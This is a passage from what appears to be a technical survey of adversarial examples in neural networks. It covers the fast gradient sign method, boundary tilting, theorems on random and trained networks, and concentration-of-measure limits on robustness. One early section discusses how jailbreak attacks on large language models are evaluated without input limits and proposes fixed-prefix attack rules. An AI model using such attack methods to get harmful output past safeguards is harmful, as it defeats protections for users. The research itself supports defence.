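The usual reply to these objections is that the ball was never meant to describe every attacker. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness inside the ball a necessary but not sufficient condition for general robustness. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a model that fails against small changes can't be trusted against an attacker with fewer limits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a reason to measure robustness even when there is no attacker. Small perturbations can reduce a network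 that outperforms people on ordinary images to random guessing, so robustness measures a kind of progress that accuracy does not measure.

This argument is sound if true labels stay fixed in the ball and the attacker has full control of the input. The first condition fails on MNIST at a budget of 0.4, where even a perfect classifier would fail the test. The second fails when the attacker holds up a printed picture, because the changes may be large but can't be precise. Passing the test also proves little, as the background attack on Mądry's network showed. But the argument is convincing for digital photographs at the standard budgets, and a network that scores 0% there has a real weakness whether or not anyone is exploiting it yet.

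Large language models have no equivalent of the ball in common use. Rando, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues explain that an image attack is interesting only if the picture still shows the same thing, so researchers needed to limit the change. A language model should never produce certain harmful content, whatever the input, so researchers let attackers write anything. As a result, they have no common limit for comparing attacks and defences. They also lack an agreed measure of success, because judging whether a reply is harmful is much harder than checking a label.

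Rando and colleagues consider the opposing view that researchers have moved from toy problems to the real one. They accept that attacks without limits are worth demonstrating when the potential harm is clear. For scientific progress, however, they recommend narrower problems with exact rules, and they doubt that researchers who can't solve those will solve the general one. As an example, they mention a rule that would let the attacker add only a fixed-length prefix to a request. This rule would avoid the difficulty that Tramèr found with MNIST, because instructions for building a bomb are harmful whatever prefix the attacker used to get them.

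## The explanation from linearity and steep gradients

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, in which many tiny changes can add up to a large one. A year earlier, when Szegedy's team found adversarial examples in deep networks, they had suspected that the networks were too nonlinear.

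### How small changes add up

A linear classifier with two classes computes the score

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose the score is positive and an attacker may change each input value by up to ε. The attacker's best move is to lower every value that has a positive weight by ε and raise every value that has a negative weight by ε. If the weights have an average size of m, ignoring their signs, the score falls by εmn. The fall grows with the number of inputs n, although no single value moves by more than ε.

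For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.05, the score falls by

8/255 × 0.05 × 3,072 ≈ 4.8.

Logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability, assigns a class a 99% probability when the score is 4.6. The attack lowers that to about 44%, so the classifier changes its answer. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, the changes would mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the score would typically move by εm√n, or about 0.09, which is 55 times less than under the attack. This fits the finding by Szegedy's team that random noise does far less harm than a deliberate change of the same size.

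An ordinary image file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so differences that small shouldn't affect a classifier's output. But in a linear classifier with enough inputs, they add up to a large change in the output when they all line up with the weights. Goodfellow and his co-authors compared this to steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside a picture.

### The fast gradient sign method

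Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks, though not linear, were close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which set negative inputs to zero and pass positive ones through unchanged. Designers favour them because they make networks easier to train.

Near an image x, the loss is approximately

loss(x + η) ≈ loss(x) + η₁g₁ + … + ηₙgₙ,

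where g₁ to gₙ are the slopes in the input gradient and η is the change to the image. Each ηᵢ must lie between −ε and ε, and the term ηᵢgᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best attack on this approximation is therefore

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one gradient calculation and one step. For logistic regression the method is exact, meaning that no other change within the ℓ∞ box increases the loss more.

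Goodfellow's team trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on adversarial ones with an ε of 0.25. On all ten digits, the same ε gave an error of 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, whose units each return the largest of several linear functions. The maxout network's average confidence on these mistakes was 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the changes are easy to see, though people can still read the digits. On ImageNet, the team used an ε of about 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store, to change the label that the GoogLeNet network gave to a photograph.

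The success of such a crude attack was their main evidence for linearity. They also plotted a maxout network's class scores while moving a digit along the attack direction. The scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the network kept giving the wrong label over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore filled broad regions rather than the scattered pockets some researchers had imagined. Broad regions would also help explain why the examples transfer between networks, if different networks resemble the same linear classifier.

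The team also tested radial basis function (RBF) networks, which respond strongly only near particular points. A simple RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. When the team tried to train deeper RBF networks, every version that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack made many errors on its own training data, and they concluded that networks that are easy to train are also easy to fool.

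### Linear classifiers that resist attack

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the calculation leaves out the size of the original score. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n grows, w·x can also grow in proportion to n, in which case the attack changes the same fraction of the score at any n. They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies n by 51. Linear SVMs had a test error of 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

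The test shows that extra pixels do not by themselves make a classifier more vulnerable. But the added pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, so the test doesn't show what happens when new inputs carry new information. In that case, vulnerability depends on how w·x grows with n. If the weights line up with the image, the terms of w·x add up and it grows like n. If positive and negative terms mostly cancel, it grows like √n, and the effect of an attack whose terms never cancel grows faster than w·x.

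Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every 100 × 100 image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images per class put almost no weight on the left half and equal weight on every pixel of the right half. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, and a person would also place such an image between the two classes.

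They argued that even on MNIST, linear classifiers fail differently from deep networks. The change that fools an SVM trained to tell 3s from 7s is easy to see and looks like the average 3 minus the average 7, a reasonable feature for the classifier to use, whereas the change that fools GoogLeNet is invisible and looks like noise.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that natural images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. A boundary can separate the classes well inside that part and still pass very close to the images in a direction along which they hardly vary.

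Suppose, for example, that every input has two values, with x₁ equal to 1 or −1 depending on the class and x₂ always 0. The score x₁ classifies every input correctly, and an attacker has to change x₁ by 1 to reach the boundary. The score x₁ + 100x₂ gives the same answers on all natural inputs because x₂ is 0, so no test on those inputs can distinguish the two classifiers. But with the second score, an attacker can reach the boundary by changing x₂ by only 0.01.

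Real data vary at least slightly in every direction, which limits the effect but does not remove it. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance along one direction is a millionth of the variance along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs, but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input.

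They found that linear SVMs tilt in this way when there is too little regularisation (too small a penalty on complicated solutions), so they treated the strongest adversarial examples as a symptom of overfitting. Results from Szegedy's team partly support this, since a stronger penalty on large weights made linear classifiers harder to fool, but also less accurate. The evidence from deep networks is less favourable, as Goodfellow and colleagues reported that common forms of regularisation did not make them much less vulnerable. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

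### Counting the linear pieces

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within each piece, the same units are active and the gradient is constant, but it jumps where a unit switches on or off. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) wrote a program that finds every such jump along a straight line between two images. They took the linear explanation to depend on an image and its adversarial example lying on the same piece, and used the program to check this.

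They found many pieces between the two. In ordinarily trained networks on one of their datasets, the line towards the adversarial example crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. For the middle half of the images, the ratio ranged from 0.99 to 1.76. Many pieces would not matter if they all had similar slopes, so the team also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way, and found an average difference of more than 250%.

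This rules out the strict version of the linear explanation, at least for the networks they tested. A weaker version could still hold, because the fast gradient sign method works as long as the loss keeps rising along one line, which can happen even if the rest of the gradient changes completely. Results from stronger attacks also suggest that networks are partly linear. If the loss were exactly linear throughout the perturbation ball, no attack could beat a single step. Against Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, 20 steps beat one by only about ten percentage points.

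Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to be robust crossed up to five times fewer pieces than ordinary ones. The more robust networks were thus more linear, the opposite of what one would expect from the phrase "too linear".

The likely reason is that linearity and steepness do different jobs. For a linear score f, the ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary is

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

A small perturbation can reach the decision boundary when the score is small relative to its slope. Linearity makes that perturbation easy to find, because the gradient at x then points straight to the nearest part of the boundary, but it doesn't make the perturbation small. Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white classifier is linear, but its score is large relative to its slope, so an input has to move about 35 units to reach the boundary. This is half the distance between a black right half of an image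 and a white one.

### Networks with random weights

A network's weights are random before training, and theorists can calculate how large its score and slope will be. They usually take a network with one output, the score f(x), whose sign gives the class, and an input x with d values of typical size 1, so x has length √d.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, set out the argument as three bounds. Each holds with high probability for positive constants a and C that do not depend on d:

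|f(x)| ≤ a

‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ C

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ C/3 for every x′ within distance 2a/C of x.

Suppose f(x) is positive and the attacker moves x in a straight line against its gradient. At the start the score falls at a rate of at least C per unit of distance. The gradient changes by at most C/3 along the way, so the rate stays at or above 2C/3. After a distance of 2a/C, the score has fallen by at least

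(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3.

This decrease is larger than a, so the score becomes negative and the network's answer changes. With a = 2 and C = 1, for example, a move of length 4 lowers the score by at least 2.67. An ImageNet input with 150,528 values has length 388, so the move is about 1% of the input's length. In general, the distance is a constant times ‖x‖/√d, so it becomes a smaller share of the input's length as d grows.

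Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, explain where such bounds come from. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)],

where each aᵢ is 1 or −1 at random, each wᵢ is a random vector of length about 1, and ψ is the activation function, such as a ReLU. The k terms have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum is about √k in size, so f(x) is about 1. The gradient is a similar sum of k vectors in random directions, and its length is also about 1.

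The third bound holds because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. An attacker can choose a direction that strongly affects one unit, but not one that strongly affects a large share of the units. A move of length R changes the input to a typical unit by only about R/√d, so the slopes of most units hardly change as long as R is much smaller than √d. Over longer distances, the function may be very complicated.

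This also answers Tanay and Griffin's objection for random networks. The terms of the score cancel, so the score grows more slowly with d than the change the attack makes to it.

### From two layers to convolutional networks

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They conjectured that the narrowing was unnecessary, and Bubeck and colleagues confirmed this for two-layer networks. For ReLUs, Bubeck and colleagues also found a single perturbation direction that works for different inputs. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to more layers.

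The result holds only for networks of limited depth, because Bartlett's team also proved that a sufficiently deep random network gives nearly the same output for every input of a given length, so it has no adversarial examples. Their example has at least d³ layers, where d is the input dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, that would be about 29 billion layers.

The two theorems from 2021 required the width to grow more slowly than exponentially in d, which left open whether extremely wide networks are safer. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that they are not. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than throughout a ball.

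Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, were harder to analyse. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its connections are not independent. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, avoided gradients by using isoperimetry, a fact about high-dimensional geometry. If the first layer's weights are equally likely to point in any direction, rotating the input has the same effect as drawing a new random network. About half of all rotations of the input then get each label, and in high dimensions nearly every rotation is close to one with the other label. (This version of the argument is for odd activation functions, where ψ(−t) = −ψ(t).)

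Daniely's proof gives no way to find the adversarial example, but Daniely and Mehalel revisited the three bounds and showed that one gradient step finds it.

| Theorem | Network | Main conditions | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Constant depth, each layer much narrower than the last | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU or smooth activation | Width less than exponential in d, and for ReLU somewhat larger than d | One gradient step |
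| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Constant depth, no exponential gaps between widths | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, almost any activation | Constant depth, any large width | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional | ReLU with constant depth and enough channels, or odd activations at any depth | None given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation (not ReLU) | Constant depth, enough channels, limited growth in channels between layers | One gradient step |

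Channels are the values stored at each position, such as red, green and blue. The distance is about ‖x‖/√d in every row, apart from logarithmic factors, but d is the number of channels at one position in Daniely's general bound and the total number of input values in Daniely and Mehalel's. The latter bound is essentially the best possible, since even a random linear function needs a move of that size. Both convolutional theorems need more channels as the image grows (Daniely's needs them to keep the distance short, even with odd activations). A colour photograph has three channels whatever its size, so the theorems don't strictly apply to an ordinary image network.

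These theorems do not depend on which inputs are common, so, as Daniely and Schacham stress, they apply even when some other classifier would be robust. Human vision suggests that such a classifier exists for photographs. But a random network has not learned to recognise anything. The theorems show that its answer changes, which counts as success under the prediction-change definition, but they do not establish whether any answer is correct.

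The predicted distances are similar to those in experiments. The changes that fooled AlexNet averaged 0.0065 per pixel value. If a typical pixel value is about 0.5, that is 1.3% of the image's length, about five times 1/√d. Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, after scaling each image to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units, compared with the 1 unit given by the formula ‖x‖/√d. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because a trained network could have steep gradients for different reasons.

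### What training leaves untouched

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest that ordinary training destroys the form of near-linearity used in Bartlett and colleagues' proof. The proof requires the gradient to hardly change near the input, but the measured gradients changed by more than 250% on average.

Some of the randomness in a network's initial weights can survive training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study data that lie entirely in a flat subspace, like points on a sheet of paper in a room. Each training step changes the weights of a first-layer unit by adding multiples of training inputs, which lie in the subspace, so the part of each weight vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random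 starting value. These leftover weights don't affect the network's output on natural inputs, but they can affect it when an attacker adds a perpendicular change to an input. This is one way the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described can arise.

Suppose the network has m hidden units, of which k are active on the input, and ℓ of the d directions are perpendicular to the data. Melamed and colleagues prove that the slope in those directions is, with high probability, at least

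√(kℓ / 2md).

In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. If the images varied only along those directions and half the units were active, the slope would be at least 0.48, which is similar to the slope of an untrained network.

A steep slope doesn't guarantee that a short move changes the answer. Melamed and colleagues prove separately that a short move does change it, and find a direction that works for many inputs. But their proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which allows fewer than ten hidden units for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image. They also show that starting from smaller random weights, or penalising large weights during training, shrinks the leftovers and makes the network more robust to perpendicular changes.

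### Why training can prefer a fragile network

Training can also produce a fragile network in directions that the data do cover. The proofs of this rely on an earlier result about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose gradient flow trains a two-layer ReLU network with the logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes, until it classifies all the training examples correctly with a small enough loss. If training then continues forever, the parameters keep growing, but their proportions settle down. They approach a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

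minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where yᵢ is the label, 1 or −1. (The first-order conditions are what calculus requires of a minimum, and other points can satisfy them too.) Roughly, training favours small parameters that still give every example a clear score. That is not the same as keeping the boundary far from the examples.

A simplified case with a linear score shows the difference. Take 100 cluster centres in 10,000 dimensions, all perpendicular to one another and each of length 100. Half have the label 1 and half have −1. The smallest weight vector that gives every centre a score equal to its label is

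w = (y₁μ₁ + … + y₁₀₀μ₁₀₀) / 10,000,

where μ₁ to μ₁₀₀ are the centres. Its length is 0.1, so each centre is only 10 units from the boundary. Yet the centres are 141 units apart, and a classifier that picked the nearest one would tolerate moves of up to about 70. The linear score is fragile because the attacker can move slightly away from all the centres on one side and towards all those on the other, and the 100 small effects add up.

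A ReLU network could avoid this weakness by giving each cluster its own unit, which stays off until an input comes close enough. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that gradient flow does not find such a solution, even when the network has more hidden units. Their data form clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. With enough training examples to cover every cluster, the trained network classifies new inputs well, but an attacker can change its classification by moving an input much less than √d. Another two-layer ReLU network would withstand moves proportional to √d. The same small change works on different inputs and different trained networks because it depends only on the clusters.

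An earlier theorem in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) required the training examples themselves to be nearly perpendicular. According to Montanari and Wu, it allowed at most about √d examples, which is 55 for images the size of CIFAR-10's. The theorem also covered only attacks on the training examples. Frei and colleagues removed both restrictions by placing the condition on the cluster centres instead.

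Real photographs are still far from meeting that condition. Even with perfectly perpendicular centres and almost no spread within clusters, it allows at most about 300 clusters for CIFAR-10-sized inputs. Raw pixel values are also never negative, so almost any two photographs are far from perpendicular. Both theorems cover only two-layer networks and training that never stops.

For deep networks and real photographs, the evidence that ordinary training misses more robust solutions comes from experiments. Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had the same architecture as an ordinary one but was far more robust, though somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. More robust parameters therefore existed for that architecture, and ordinary training did not find them.

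## The explanation from high-dimensional geometry

Adversarial training made Mądry's network more robust but did not stop every attack. The geometric explanation implies that any classifier, however it is designed or trained, will remain vulnerable unless it makes almost no mistakes. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not extremely small, a property called concentration of measure. The inputs that a classifier gets wrong form such a set, so nearly every input should have a misclassified input close by.

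Daniely applied this kind of geometry to a network's random weights. Most theorems of this type instead hold for every classifier, under assumptions about the inputs.

### Counting flips on the Boolean cube

The calculation is simplest on the cube, where Diochnos and colleagues assume that all strings of n bits are equally likely. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, and call those strings the error set. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, an attacker succeeds by changing an input into any string in this set. The number of vulnerable inputs therefore depends on how the errors are arranged in the cube.

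With four bits, for example, the error set might be 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000. An attacker who can flip at most one bit can reach an error from 11 of the 16 strings. If the errors are instead 0000, 0001, 1110 and 1111, the attacker can reach one from all 16, even though there is one fewer error. The first set is a Hamming ball, which contains every string within one flip of 0000. In 1966 Lawrence Harper proved that no set of the same size has fewer strings within a given number of flips than a Hamming ball does, so a Hamming ball is the best possible arrangement of a classifier's errors. Results like this, which identify the shape that grows least when it expands, are called isoperimetric inequalities.

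To see how far away the errors are in this best case, put the centre of the ball at the string of all 0s. The error set then consists of the strings with the fewest 1s. The number of 1s in a random string roughly follows a bell curve with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. The lowest 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the error set contains the strings with at most about

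n/2 − 2.33 × √n/2 ≈ n/2 − 1.17√n

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of all n-bit strings wrong, and these are the strings with the fewest 1s. Half of all strings have n/2 or fewer 1s, so an attacker can move any of them into the error set by turning off at most about 1.17√n bits. At n = 10,000, the number of 1s has a standard deviation of 50, and the error set contains the strings with 4,883 or fewer 1s. About 117 flips are then enough for half of all inputs, and twice as many are enough for 99%. Any other error set of the same size is at least as easy for the attacker to reach.

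For large n, the number of flips that raises the risk from μ to μ′ is at most about

(√n/2) × [Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)],

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations. Greater accuracy helps surprisingly little. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only raises the 117 flips to about 238. Diochnos and colleagues checked the formula by direct calculation at n = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and proved a slightly weaker bound of 1.52√n flips for every n.

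### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the same idea in real space. They trained classifiers to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

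The team attacked the network with a version of PGD that returned to the sphere after every step, so the true label could not change. The attack found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

On a sphere, the best arrangement of the errors is a cap, the part that a flat cut slices off. The average distance to a cap containing a share μ of the sphere is about

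Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

At n = 500 this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million, roughly the highest rate consistent with the error-free test. The team also measured 60 networks of three different designs during training, while their error rates were still high enough to estimate. All were close to this limit, so the geometry explains the results on this problem well.

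A simpler network shows how such rare errors can survive training. After rotating the coordinates, it computes a weighted sum of their squares, α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀², and classifies a point as on the outer sphere if the sum is above 1. It classifies every point correctly if all the weights lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, although more than half of its weights were outside this range. A random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so weights that are too high and too low average out. But an attacker can cause an error by shifting the length into the coordinates with the worst weights.

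With an unlimited supply of new training points, the same network learned a perfect solution. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another robust classifier for this problem, based on linking any two points less than about √2 apart. Points on the inner sphere nearly all link to one another, while those on the outer sphere link to nothing. Errors are therefore avoidable in this geometry, but if any occur, they lie close to most inputs.

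### From spheres to concentrated spaces in general

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* proves a general version that does not require knowing the best shape for the error set. The concentration function α(b) is the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of the probability. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly as b grows.

Now suppose that a classifier's error rate is larger than α(b), but that at least half of all inputs are farther than b from every error. Expanding that half by b would leave out at most α(b) of the probability, so the expansion would have to include some errors. Those errors would be within b of an input in that half, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of all inputs must therefore lie within b of an error, and all but at most α(b₂) of inputs lie within b + b₂ of one.

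The theorem applies to many spaces, including spheres, cubes and bell-curve distributions. It also covers any inputs made of independent features, with distance counted as the number of features changed. If the features are bits that may favor 0 or 1, an error rate of 1% guarantees that half of all inputs are within about 2.3√n flips of an error. The distance is 1.17√n when 0 and 1 are equally likely.

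Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, uses optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. His condition says that moving a class distribution P onto any other distribution Q costs at most

σ × √(2 × KL(Q‖P)).

The cost is the root-mean-square distance moved. KL is the relative entropy, which measures how much Q differs from P. For Gaussian data, σ is the standard deviation in a single direction.

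Let A be the error set and B the set of inputs farther than ε from it. Restricting P to A gives a relative entropy of ln(1/P(A)), and the same holds for B. We can move A's distribution onto B's by going through P, and the cost is at most the sum of the two parts. But every point of B is more than ε from A, so

ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/P(A))) + σ√(2 ln(1/P(B))).

With an error rate of 1%, the first term is about 3.03σ. If ε is twice that, or 6.07σ, B contains at most 1% of the inputs, so robust accuracy is at most 1%. A move of 6.07σ is fairly small, since Gaussian data with 3,072 values typically lies 55σ from its mean.

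### Theorems about images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider images as points in the cube [0,1]ⁿ. They take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube, and write U for the highest value of that class's probability density. A random image from the class is then either already misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

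1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

This is the corrected form; the paper prints the exponent as −2πε². If ten classes divided the cube equally and images were spread evenly within each class, U would be 10 and the probability at ε = 1 would be at least 93%, regardless of the number of pixels. For comparison, two random points in a cube of CIFAR-10's dimension are typically about 23 apart.

Unlike the theorems about error sets, this one covers perfect classifiers too, because it uses the constant-in-the-ball definition.

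Photographs do not fill the cube evenly. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that they come from a generator, a function that turns d bell-curve numbers into an image. The generator is smooth, meaning that moving its input by some distance moves the image by at most L times as much. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share of images within distance η of another label is at least

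1 − √(π/2) × e^(−η²/2L²).

At η = 2L this is 83%. If L is 1 and the images typically have length √d, a change of 2L is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The altered image also comes from the generator, so it is as natural as the original.

Fawzi and colleagues also use the theorem to explain transfer. If two accurate classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, a single small change fools both on nearly as many images as the formula gives, with a loss of at most 2δ. (Fooling a classifier here means only changing its answer.)

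These theorems can explain the failures of real networks only if several premises hold. The network must keep making some mistakes, the data must be spread out as the theorems assume, and the guaranteed distances, such as √n flips, must be small in practice. The theorems also treat the error set as an arbitrary set of a given size, although a real network's mistakes depend on its design and training.

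### Similar error rates, very different robustness

A network's error rate does not determine how close its mistakes are to the images it classifies correctly. On RobustBench, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and the most robust one make similar numbers of mistakes on unaltered images, but attacks that always fool the ordinary network fail against the robust one on most images.

Gilmer and colleagues found the same problem with MNIST. They looked for an error set that contained 1% of the digits but lay as far as possible from the rest. They chose a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and placed the boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most.

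| MNIST error set | Share of digits | Average ℓ2 distance to it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space across the direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Half-space across a direction of little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Mądry's adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

A distance of 6.59 is equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.24 on a scale of 0 to 1. No theorem that uses only the error rate can therefore show that a 1% error set on MNIST must be closer than that. The ordinary network's mistakes are much closer, and Mądry's network makes twice as many mistakes but keeps them almost four times as far away. (The distances for the two networks come from attacks, so the true ones may be smaller.)

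Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with real CIFAR-10 networks, using an image generator with 100 inputs. Under the limit, a change of 10% of the image's length is enough to alter any classifier's answer for at least a quarter of images. In practice, a change of only about 0.02% was enough for a quarter of images with ordinary networks, and 0.2% with an adversarially trained network. Fawzi and colleagues think their estimate of the generator's smoothness makes the limit too high. When they measured changes to the generator's inputs instead, where the limit doesn't depend on smoothness, it was only about four to six times the measured values.

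On the Boolean cube, a simple error set can also be much closer than the geometric limit. At n = 10,000, an error set containing one string in 1,024 could be as far as 155 flips from half of all strings. The earlier classifier that is wrong only when the first ten bits are all 1 has an error set of this size, but an attacker needs five flips on average to reach it and never more than ten. Within the geometric limit, a network's design and training determine how close its errors are.

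### Whether √n is a small number of flips

Flipping 117 bits in a string of 10,000 changes only 1.2% of it, while two random strings of that length differ in about 5,000 places. At n = 100, the same formula gives about 12 flips, or 12% of the string. Learning theorists often consider even smaller budgets of around log n flips, which is about 13 at n = 10,000 using base-2 logarithms.

For emails, flipping even 1% of the bits can be a large change. Suppose a filter uses a list of 10,000 words, each of which appears independently in 1% of emails. The average email then contains 100 of the listed words. The theorem for independent bits guarantees that half of all emails are within about 230 flips of an error. But two random emails differ in only about 198 bits, so 230 flips are enough to turn one into the other. A sharper theorem for rare words might guarantee errors within fewer flips, but this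 one gives no reason to expect a small change to fool the filter.

The choice of distance also matters. Suppose a classifier labels images in [0,1]ⁿ only by whether the first pixel value is above 1/2. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change its answer on only about 6% of images spread evenly over the cube, however large n is. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weak for ℓ∞ attacks on the cube and is hard to improve because some examples nearly match it.

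Dohmatob gives a much stronger ℓ∞ result, in which the change needed in each of p features shrinks as 1/√p. This result cannot hold for every classifier. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a classifier is wrong only when the first feature is more than 2.33σ above its mean. Its error rate is 1%, but an attacker starting from a typical input must raise that feature by about 2.33σ to cause an error, however many other features there are.

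Dohmatob also attacked an MNIST network, and its accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply as the attack budget grew. He took this as a sign that MNIST might be concentrated. The evidence is weak, since any network would produce such a curve if its decision boundary were about equally far from most images.

### How spread out photographs are

The formula from Shafahi and colleagues becomes useless if a class occupies a small part of the cube, because the class's density U must then be very high. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image ranged over only half of the scale, U would be at least 2^3,072. The formula would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, which is more than twice the typical distance between two random points in that smaller cube.

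If all images lay on a surface with no thickness, their density would be infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each image, which gives the surface some thickness. But with noise of up to 8/255 per value, the maximum density U could still be as large as about 16ⁿ for images with n values.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how much of the cube image classes occupy. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images sorted by the program that made them. For each class, they fitted the smallest box around its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary. They then calculated

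λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. A box with the same volume and equal sides would have sides of about 0.45 in the first case and 0.054 in the second, while the whole cube has sides of 1. In 3,072 dimensions, a box with sides of 0.45 has a volume of roughly 10^−1,070.

With λ = 0.80, the formula applies only when the root-mean-square change is above about 0.5, or half the range from black to white. Typical successful attacks in the study changed each value by only 0.001 to 0.01. The volumes are rough estimates because the team had only 300 to 500 original photographs per class of seeds or food, and made the rest by flipping, cropping and filtering them. More varied photographs would probably need larger boxes. But for the formula to apply to changes of 0.01, λ would have to be about 0.0003 or less, so the conclusion does not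 depend on precise volumes.

If a classifier withstands every ℓ2 change of length ε on most images of a class, the cube theorem implies that those images occupy a tiny volume. Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved a version of this in 2023, in which the volume must shrink exponentially as the dimension grows. They also proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes are both small in volume and far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could check only the volume condition, because measuring the separation between entire image distributions is generally intractable.

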